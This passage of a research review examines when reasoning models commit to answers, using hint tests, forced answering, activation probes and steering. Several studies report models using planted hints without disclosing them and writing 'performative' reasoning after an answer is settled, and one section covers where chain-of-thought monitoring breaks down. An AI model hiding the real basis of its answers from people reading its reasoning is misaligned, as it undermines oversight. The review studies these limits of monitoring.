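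Having the model write an abstract outline first worked better. A step in the outline might be "calculate the ratio", without the value. Outlining first lowered all three measures, and models trained on reasoning from a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on the reasoning that concealed the answer.

The result suggests that hint tests shouldn't rely on what the written reasoning mentions. It doesn't show that reasoning depends as much on an ordinary hint, because the model can still reject the hint.

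### Incomplete reasoning that the model still needs

A model can read a hint like "the answer is B" in a single pass, without needing to write anything about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests hints that take work to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added hints of varying difficulty. One hint gives the answer as the length of a string of Latin words plus 4,002. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the hint.

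METR examined 21,272 responses to hints that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, and found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. This standard is looser than that of most hint tests. If the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", a response passes if it shows the calculation, even if it says the numbers came from a dream. When METR required a response to mention the hint to pass, models did so unreliably, even for complex hints. The prompts also pushed models to use the hints, which may have made them more open about doing so.

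The looser standard is the relevant one for early commitment. If the model needs several written steps to work out a hint, that hint can't have fixed the answer before the reasoning began, whether or not the model discloses where the numbers came from.

*cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated an earlier comparison of simple and complex hints on 11 models, including GPT-5.5. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, which is 2, or C. With simple hints, models chose the hinted wrong answer without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that models may have ignored the complex hints, so the small increase doesn't prove that they disclose complex hints more often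 when they use them.

Which hints require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. More capable models may therefore be able to follow harder hints without writing out the steps, though so far they often write them out anyway. In a further test with five families of complex hints, every model wrote out the decoding in at least 70% of the responses that followed a given kind of hint, even where it could have decoded the hint silently. Dhoot suspects that models do this because of their training. If so, different training could make them stop.

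## Cutting the reasoning short to find when the answer settles

Planted hints can show that something outside the written reasoning affected an answer, but not when the answer settled. Forced answering can show when, because researchers can repeat it after every sentence of the reasoning and look for the point after which the answer stays the same.

### Four sentences of reasoning in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters whose reasoning averaged only four sentences. They gave the model none of its own reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, they asked for the most likely answer and checked whether it matched the answer after the full reasoning.

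They also had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In the problem about televisions, the rewrite changed the share of owners with at least four from 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, although the correct choice, 7.2%, is slightly closer.

To compare sets of questions, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the share of the reasoning that came before the cut or the mistake. The area above this curve is 0 if the answer never changed, and it grows as the answer depends more on the reasoning.

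| Questions | Area, reasoning cut | Area, mistake planted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science sets. On LogiQA it changed many answers without making them much more accurate. Adding a mistake to the reasoning had a larger effect than cutting it short on every set, but some of the difference may be chance, because the model also rewrote everything after the mistake.

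On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less, and models of any size changed theirs less when the sums were easier. This is probably because a larger model can answer more of these questions in a single pass, so it needs the written steps less. The content of the steps mattered when the model did need them, since replacing them with a string of dots brought no gain in accuracy.

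### A jump at one sentence

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, which gives researchers many more places to cut. Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence *i* they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ, the probability of the answer's most likely first token. The change at each sentence is

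Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest Δᵢ the commitment boundary.

The size of the largest jump is the evidence that answers settle abruptly. This definition alone doesn't show it, because every response has a largest jump. In gpt-oss-20b's responses to the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence at most sentences was close to either its starting level or its final level.

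The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Its position depended more on the model than on the questions.

These positions come only from questions on which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues dropped every response where the model was already right without reasoning, and every response where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Across all questions, including those the model could answer immediately, the final answer would be available earlier on average.

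They also dropped responses in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can, because the first token doesn't show which answer the model will give. This removed 57% of gemma-4-26B's responses on AIME 2025, leaving at most 39 of 90, so the model's early boundary on that set is based on few cases.

On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's responses averaged 688 tokens when the model made a confident guess before the boundary and later dropped it, and 306 tokens when it made no such guess. In a typical pair of responses to the same problem, 71% of the guesses that appeared in either response appeared in both, so the guesses seem to come mostly from the problem rather than from random sampling in one response.

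Scalena and colleagues tested both sides of the boundary. They changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two columns differ in more than where the changes were made. In the first, the reasoning ended at the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text to work from. In the second, the model had the whole response, including an undamaged version of everything up to the boundary. The test confirms that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer, and that the numbers in that text affect the answer.

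Later text can still influence the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs. Later text usually agrees with the answer, so its influence becomes visible only when someone changes it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points to one way this can happen. It kept a correct chain of steps and changed only the closing line to state a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B gave that wrong answer 73% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. Some of the numbers that Scalena and colleagues changed may also have been restatements of the answer.

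Restatements also make the boundary harder to interpret. If a sentence completes a calculation and gives its result, the forced answer will jump there because the text now contains the answer, not because the model made an early internal decision. The jump in confidence looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires another measure, such as the outside reader or the probes that Boppana and colleagues compared with forced answers.

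### Answers that never change

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how often the final answer is available before any reasoning. They kept the questions that Scalena and colleagues would have dropped, and forced an answer after every sentence on four kinds of task. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

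On numerical questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer also changed about seven times per response, often returning to its earlier value within three sentences. Datta and colleagues therefore smoothed the answers, counting a new one only after it had lasted for several consecutive sentences. This reduced the number of changes to fewer than two per response. The table shows the share of questions on which the smoothed answer never changed.

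| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 23.5% | 14.6% |

The 32% average obscures these differences between tasks. Without the tool task, the smoothed figures imply that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on about 43% of questions, and on the numerical questions alone it changed on 76%. "Decide early" is a fair description of how the model chooses a tool, but it doesn't fit well with how the model solves mathematics problems.

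An answer that never changes was not necessarily settled from the start. The model may have guessed blindly and later reached the same answer by reasoning. This will happen fairly often on multiple-choice questions with four options and rarely on questions whose answer can be any number.

Results on forecasting questions were similar to those on multiple choice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's forced answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in the candidate that was already ahead. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates.

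Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured accuracy instead of agreement. They cut off Qwen3-14B's reasoning at fixed points on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The model scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% with 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. The last score was almost the same as with its full reasoning. Swapping in reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

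This gradual rise is compatible with abrupt changes on individual questions. If the right answer appears suddenly after 400 tokens on one question and after 4,000 on another, the average over many questions can still rise smoothly.

The same model can also reach an answer sooner on the same questions if someone asks it to. When Carlon and colleagues told the model to be concise and aim for a usable answer early, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of the gain came from runs that had already finished, but a difference of 2.7 points remained among unfinished runs.

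### The lean towards yes or no

A forced answer records which option is ahead, but not how close the contest is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the margin at every token. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it fill in a fixed template whose last line contains the verdict. At each earlier token they computed

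δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the total probability of continuing with any of a set of phrases that mean "yes", and P(no) is the same for "no". If those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.08, δ is about 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference for "yes" over "no".

Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed from the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it never favours the other answer. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the first token at which a reader could identify the verdict. They could not have measured commitment by letting the model finish from each point, because they used greedy decoding, which reproduces the original ending from any point.

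The preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict on three versions of the even-or-odd question, and an average of 31 tokens before it on the question of whether one sum is larger than another. The verdict appeared around token 43 in the standard even-or-odd version and around token 37 in the comparison. The preference therefore settled a little past the middle of the response in the standard even-or-odd version and within roughly the first six tokens in the comparison.

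The comparison was also the only task on which the model made mistakes, with an accuracy of 84%. In eight of the wrong responses, the preference had settled on the wrong answer before the model wrote it, so the measure tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not that answer is correct.

These leads are short, but so are the responses, and part of each lead may be labels and set phrases that the template requires between a result and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the template affects the length of the lead, and the lead was shorter in a replication with a stricter format. The definition also can be applied only to a complete response, because δ could still change sign before the end.

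### What forced answers miss

The phrase that forces an answer can cause a mistake. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, asked Qwen3-32B for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. When they cut the thinking after its first tenth and forced an answer, the model gave 50. When they let it continue freely from the same point, it gave the correct answer, −50, in all eight attempts. Another problem applies the function 2ˣ four times to 1 and then takes the square root. The forced answer was 4, the value after two applications, while the free continuations all gave the correct answer, 256.

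Wang and Zhu treat an answer as recoverable from a given point if at least six of eight free continuations get it right, or seven for models with thinking turned off. By this measure, 52% to 88% of the tokens in a response came after the answer became recoverable, with the highest shares on programming tasks. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the answer was recoverable after a tenth of the reasoning on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but an answer forced at that point was right on only 34%.

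They call the difference the detection–extraction gap. They state in the abstract that forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable cases, but that figure seems to be 208 failures out of all 500 problems. Those 208 failures are about 59% of the roughly 350 recoverable problems.

To explain the gap, they point out that

P(right | free) − P(right | forced) ≤ TV(free, forced)

This follows because the total variation distance, TV, is at least as large as the difference in probability for any single outcome, such as the right answer. The inequality holds whatever the model does, so it measures how much the forcing phrase changes the output but doesn't explain why. Wang and Zhu do show that the gap shrinks from 54 points at the first tenth of the reasoning to under 5 points at seven tenths, and that it appears with five different forcing phrases.

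A free continuation lets the model go on reasoning, so their results don't establish their conclusion that models know the answer before they can state it. In the alternating sum, the model may not have worked out the sign until after the cut. Their own control supports this reading. On MATH-500, eight attempts from scratch scored only 1.4 points lower than eight continuations from the first tenth of the reasoning. The answer was "recoverable" mainly because the model can solve the problem, which would make it recoverable even before the first word.

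On harder science questions, the first part of the reasoning seemed to matter more. A vote among eight complete solutions written from scratch scored 14 to 20 points below Wang and Zhu's method, which votes among continuations. But the vote from scratch also scored well below a single ordinary response, which is odd for such a vote and makes the comparison hard to trust.

A forced answer shows what the model would answer with no further work, so the gap between it and the answer from a free continuation comes at least partly from the work that remains. The 52% to 88% therefore doesn't measure how much a model writes after deciding.

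Some looser methods of forcing an answer insert only the marker that ends the thinking and leave the model to write its reply. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes carry on reasoning in the reply and then write a second end marker. Depending on the method for choosing when to stop, this happened in 23% to 34% of QwQ-32B's responses on average, but in only 1% to 3% of Qwen3-14B's. It never happened in the cases they examined where the model had ended its thinking itself. For one model, the rate rose as they cut more of the reasoning, reaching about 40% when they removed nearly all of it.

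The text before the second marker looked like ordinary thinking, with frequent "Wait"s, and it was longer when the model would have had more thinking left to do. A researcher who scored only the final answer would credit the shortened reasoning with work that the model did afterwards. Asking the model to answer immediately is even less reliable, because *Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that models keep reasoning when told not to. Boppana and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying the start of an answer field and letting the model generate only one token.

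### First guesses that the model overrules

An early guess can affect a response without fixing its conclusion. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer each question 64 times without thinking, then compared these first guesses with the answer the model gave after thinking. They split the questions in half by how close the guesses were to that answer. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

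| Task | Accuracy of first guess | Accuracy after thinking | Tokens, closer guesses | Tokens, further guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 |
| Logic questions | 29.4% | 54.0% | 2,966 | 4,214 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 7,935 | 9,764 |

Across the three models, responses were 21% to 43% longer when the guess was further from the eventual answer. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 first guessed 2. It spelled out the word, counted 3, then wrote that it might be making a mistake and started again.

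Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long responses, so Dang and colleagues measured the length of the model's thinking before it first reached an answer. That part was about equally long whatever the guess, and the extra length came afterwards, when the model was rechecking.

In one test with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, while accuracy fell only slightly on the easy tasks and rose on the hard ones. This is weak evidence about the first answer itself, because without the question the model has less to check its answer against.

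In their other, more direct test, they trained the model on false statements about the answers to questions where the guesses had been close to the final answer. Its responses averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 for a control model trained on false statements about other questions. Training on true statements, for questions where the guesses had been far off, shortened responses from 601 tokens to 412. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4% with the false statements and rose from 67.0% to 76.6% with the true ones.

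So a wrong first guess sometimes became the final answer, but it mainly led the model to treat a correct result as doubtful, which is almost the reverse of post-hoc reasoning. On AIME 2024, the other two models never guessed right at first, yet they solved 63% and 73% of the problems after thinking.

### Is the rest of the reasoning wasted?

Scalena and colleagues tried stopping the model once its forced answer had stopped changing, using a probe that predicts from the activations when that boundary has passed. On MATH-500, the setting that stopped earliest saved 39% of the reasoning but kept 89% of the full accuracy. A setting that stopped later saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of 6%. The boundary is defined in hindsight, as the point after which the answer did not change. While the model is still writing, a confident guess that it will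 later drop can look the same as a settled answer.

Koh and colleagues have more direct evidence that continued reasoning can be useful. They tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a method that inserts an end marker to cut the thinking once the model is confident of its answer. The model sometimes kept reasoning anyway, but raising its attention to the marker made it stop properly. Among the MATH-500 responses that had continued past the cut, this lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy rose slightly among the other responses, so the intervention didn't simply damage the model. In the first group, the extra reasoning had been correcting answers that the model was already confident of.

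Further reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Wang and Zhu examined 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with its full reasoning but right when stopped early. In all of them, the full response had reached the correct answer first and then replaced it. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had the model finish its reasoning from many intermediate points and found that the most common answer was at least as accurate as the original final one. Any gain may come partly from taking a vote.

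Later sentences that leave the answer unchanged may still have been a real check that found nothing wrong. Scalena and colleagues similarly caution that their method measures only the effect on the forced answer, and that the later text could have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence. Testing whether the checking is real requires an earlier mistake that it could correct. Jiang and colleagues' experiment included such mistakes, and Qwen3-8B's later solutions rarely corrected them.

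## Reading the answer from activations before it is written

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, and the phrase that forces it can cause mistakes. A probe only reads activations that the model has already computed, so researchers can apply it at every token without changing the response. How much they can conclude from a successful probe depends on how they trained it and what they compared it with.

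### How to train and test a probe

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used probes on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. If h is the list of activations at one position in one layer, the probe computes

Wh + b

This gives ten scores, one for each digit, and the probe predicts the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts W and b to raise the score of the correct digit, and leaves the language model unchanged. Kudo and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others.

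The 2,000 new problems are a held-out set, which guards against memorisation. A probe with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training examples through accidental patterns that don't carry over to new ones. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to read the answer to a logic puzzle from activations computed before the reasoning. Accuracy reached 96% on the training puzzles but never exceeded 19.3% on new ones, where chance was 17.6%. Without the held-out puzzles, the largest probe's accuracy would have looked like strong evidence that the model had decided early.

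A held-out set protects less well against inflated scores when researchers also use it to choose between probes. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of each model and reported the result for the layer that did best on the test questions. The best of dozens of scores will be slightly too high by luck, but the effects they found are much larger than this error.

### Simple sums before the reasoning, longer ones during it

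To solve the hardest of Kudo and colleagues' problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?", the model has to find C, then B, then A. The table shows the probes' best accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, first while the model read the problem and then while it wrote its steps.

| Value | Sums needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
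| A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model had worked out the single sum before it started writing, but not the final answer. The other models showed much the same pattern on a two-sum problem. The figures of 49% and 25% are still well above the 10% expected from guessing a digit. Some of the difference may come from the single-digit rule, since an equation like A = 9 + B leaves only one possible value for A.

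Some problems also included an equation that the model didn't need. The probes could read its value with 99% accuracy before the reasoning began, even though the worked examples in the prompt showed it was irrelevant. A value can therefore be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

To test whether the early values mattered, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of B's equation with those from a problem where B had a different value. In all 2,000 test cases, the model then wrote steps that led to the other problem's answer. But when they made it write the original steps despite the swap, it gave the original answer every time. The early value therefore affected the answer only through the written steps.

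The first result is less conclusive than it seems, because the swapped positions include the last number in B's equation. The model may have copied a different number into its steps instead of using a stored value for B. The second result doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that the final answer depended on the text.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that the answer became readable even later on a longer task, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt contains the whole list, so it determines the correct answer. Yet after Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last item, the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of only 51%. This rose to 94% after the last item. The model also did little better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning, so the probe probably wasn't just missing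 an answer the model had already worked out.

On general knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues' probes detected some information about the answer within the first few tokens. These early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it skipped reasoning. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the early signal is a vague impression rather than a worked-out plan. It could also mean that the probes, which read one position at a time, missed some of the information available to the model.

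### Why pooling many positions helps

Kudo and colleagues could train a separate probe for each position because their problems followed a fixed template. The long reasoning of a model like DeepSeek-R1 has no template, so the 500th token might be part of a calculation in one response and a comma in another. Boppana and colleagues wanted one probe that could predict R1's eventual choice among four options from any point in its reasoning. A probe that read a single token's activations was right 32% of the time. An attention probe, which pools the activations of all the tokens so far, was right 88% of the time.

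An attention probe learns which positions to rely on. In the version that *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes, training produces a list of numbers q, and the activations xᵢ at each position receive the weight

aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

The probe adds up the activations in these proportions and applies a linear classifier to the total. If one of three positions has a score q · x of 3 and the others have 0, that position gets 91% of the weight. The probe can therefore find the few tokens that carry information about the answer, wherever they are. Scalena and colleagues used the same kind of probe to detect the commitment boundary.

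A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself, from information that the model had not yet combined. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an attention probe on random answers, and the probe did no better than chance. That control is weak, because no probe could learn to predict random answers to new questions. The results by layer are more convincing. On R1, attention probes worked only from about layer 20 onward, although the earlier layers already contain the words of the question. A probe that solved the questions itself should have worked on those layers too. This argument is weaker for GPT-OSS, where probes on the first few layers had some success.

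### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with forced answers and an outside reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at each point in the reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions need several steps.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing slopes. They divide the reasoning into twentieths, measure how fast each method's accuracy is rising in each part, and average

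|Δprobe − Δreader|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole reasoning while the reader's rises from 0.25 to 0.85. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the measure is 0.50. If both had risen by 0.40, the measure would be 0, even if the probe had been more accurate throughout.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
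| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for R1 and more modest for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half its gap on the easy ones. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, and their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was just 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern, so poor probe transfer can't be the main explanation.

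Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The gap shows that an answer was available before the text revealed it. The reasoning may still have been a real check on that answer, so the gap doesn't mean the reasoning was only for show. The size of the gap also depends on the reader's instructions, which told it not to solve the question on its own and to make no prediction when in doubt. On easy questions, a reader that ignored the reasoning and just answered the question would often match R1's choice, because both would usually be right.

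### Larger models have the answer sooner

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and reader was smaller in the smaller models, especially early in the reasoning.

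A natural explanation is that a larger model can recall more answers directly, while a smaller one has to reason its way to them. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that larger models' answers depended less on written reasoning, which fits this explanation. But the figures for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models may be too low, because probes failed at many of their layers. Boppana and colleagues suspect a training problem caused the failures.

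### Does backtracking reflect a change of mind?

R1 and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often when a probe indicated that their answer was settled, which suggests that phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider" are more than habit. Boppana and colleagues picked out the R1 responses to MMLU-Redux in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that (215 of 522). Gemini then labelled every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the steady responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

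The steady responses had these moments about half as often as the rest, so the counts don't support the abstract's stronger claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. Difficulty may also explain much of the difference, because a hard question makes the probe's reading less steady and the model more likely to reconsider, even if no particular "Wait" marks a change in the activations.

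Timing should help separate these explanations. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. The results also changed a good deal with the size of the window and the shift, so the link between individual phrases and changes in the activations remains unclear.

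In some individual cases, the model changes its answer even after the probe has become confident in an earlier one. When R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

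### Stopping once the probe is confident

Reading the answer early with a probe could save computing time. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's choice as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at different thresholds.

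Xu and colleagues were more cautious and checked only the first five tokens. If the probe was confident by then, they switched off Qwen3-32B's thinking and let it answer directly. The model skipped thinking on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of MMLU questions, but on none of the odd-or-even problems. Average accuracy over 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points. Both methods need a fixed list of possible answers, which many real requests don't have.

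### Forecasts that are mostly ready before the reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* examined models that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. The models read a question and some news articles, reason about them, and then state an answer and the probability that it is right. When forced to answer without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual answer on two thirds of questions. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

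Some of the mismatches in the other third may be due to chance. Even at the lowest temperature tested, a single response from the 8-billion-parameter version gave that model's most common answer only 66% of the time, so a mismatch may not mean the reasoning changed the forecast.

The study's probes used the 8-billion-parameter model's activations to predict whether its forecast would turn out to be correct, not which answer it would give. At the end of the prompt, their AUROC was already about 0.76, and a probe late in the reasoning did no better. The model's own stated probabilities separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, but they were too high. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, while the late probe's estimates stayed close to the actual rates.

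The researchers also removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the wording of the reasoning changed no more than expected by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, so the activations reflected an influence that the text did not show.

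However, predicting early whether a model's answer will be correct doesn't show that the model has already chosen that answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer, even if the model hadn't yet chosen one.

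### Is the probe reading the question or the decision?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how easily difficulty can pass for information about a particular response. AUROC compares pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect response. If λ is the share of pairs in which both responses are to the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different questions)

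A probe that detects only a question's difficulty gives every response to that question the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 within a question but can still be very high between questions. With one response per question, λ is 0, and the overall AUROC can't distinguish this probe from one that detects how a particular attempt is going.

Bulut tested this on 128 mathematics problems with 256 responses each from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the first four tokens predicted whether a response would be correct with an AUROC of 0.849, about the same as an earlier published result. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses to compare, the same probe scored 0.496, about chance, so its overall score came mostly from separating hard problems from easy ones. A new probe, trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem, reached only 0.556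 after 32 tokens.

A probe can't predict from difficulty alone whether a model will choose B or C, so this objection doesn't apply directly to Boppana and colleagues' results, but a milder version does. If R1 answers B to some question in 90% of runs, a probe can learn to predict B from the question, without any information about the run in progress. As with the refusal probes, a reading taken before the first token can't distinguish runs that will end in different answers. Testing the probe on several responses per question would show when it starts to separate those runs.

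A probe might also detect the correct answer rather than the one the model will give. Han and colleagues checked this on 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. Their attention probe, applied throughout the model's thinking, gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. Even before the text had referred to any option by its letter, the probe did far better than chance. On these questions the probe was clearly predicting the model's own answer, though perhaps from the argument already written.

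Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier helps with that last problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for a model whose options include abstaining. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.63, while the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. Without the comparison, the earlier scores might have been mistaken for evidence of a weak early decision. The final score may reflect a conclusion that the model had just written.

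To check that their probe could detect an answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for it to the activations at the end of MMLU prompts. The probe recovered the signal 88% of the time at a tenth of full strength. Without the signal, it identified the model's answer 26.6% of the time, where chance was 25%. So the probe worked, but the model may store its answer in a form unlike the artificial signal. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe that pooled only 64 tokens also found almost nothing a quarter of the way through the thinking. Early answers in R1 therefore don't guarantee that a smaller model has early answers, or that a weaker probe would find them.

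Even a probe that passes all these checks may be detecting a tentative answer that the model can still change, as R1 did with the Python question. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes' confidence closely matched their accuracy, so about one in ten readings at 90% confidence pointed to an answer the model did not end up giving. A stronger test of whether the activations determine the answer is to change them, for instance by steering along a direction that a probe has found, and see whether the answer changes too.

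## Changing internal states to test whether early decisions cause the answer

To test whether an early answer affects the reply, researchers usually steer the model by changing its activations, then check whether the answer changes.

### A vector and a control of equal size

The simplest steering vector is the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, w = μ(yes) − μ(no), which Cox and colleagues also used as a probe. Adding αw to the activations pushes the model towards "yes" if α is positive and towards "no" if it is negative. If the activations start at the "no" average, α = 1 moves them exactly to the "yes" average, and α = 8 moves them past it by seven times the distance between the two averages.

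A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's computation, and a model reduced to guessing on yes/no questions will change its answer about half the time. Researchers therefore need a comparison vector r of the same length that has nothing to do with the answer. Cox and colleagues drew a random one for each question, with

r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

so that r is perpendicular to w and equally long.

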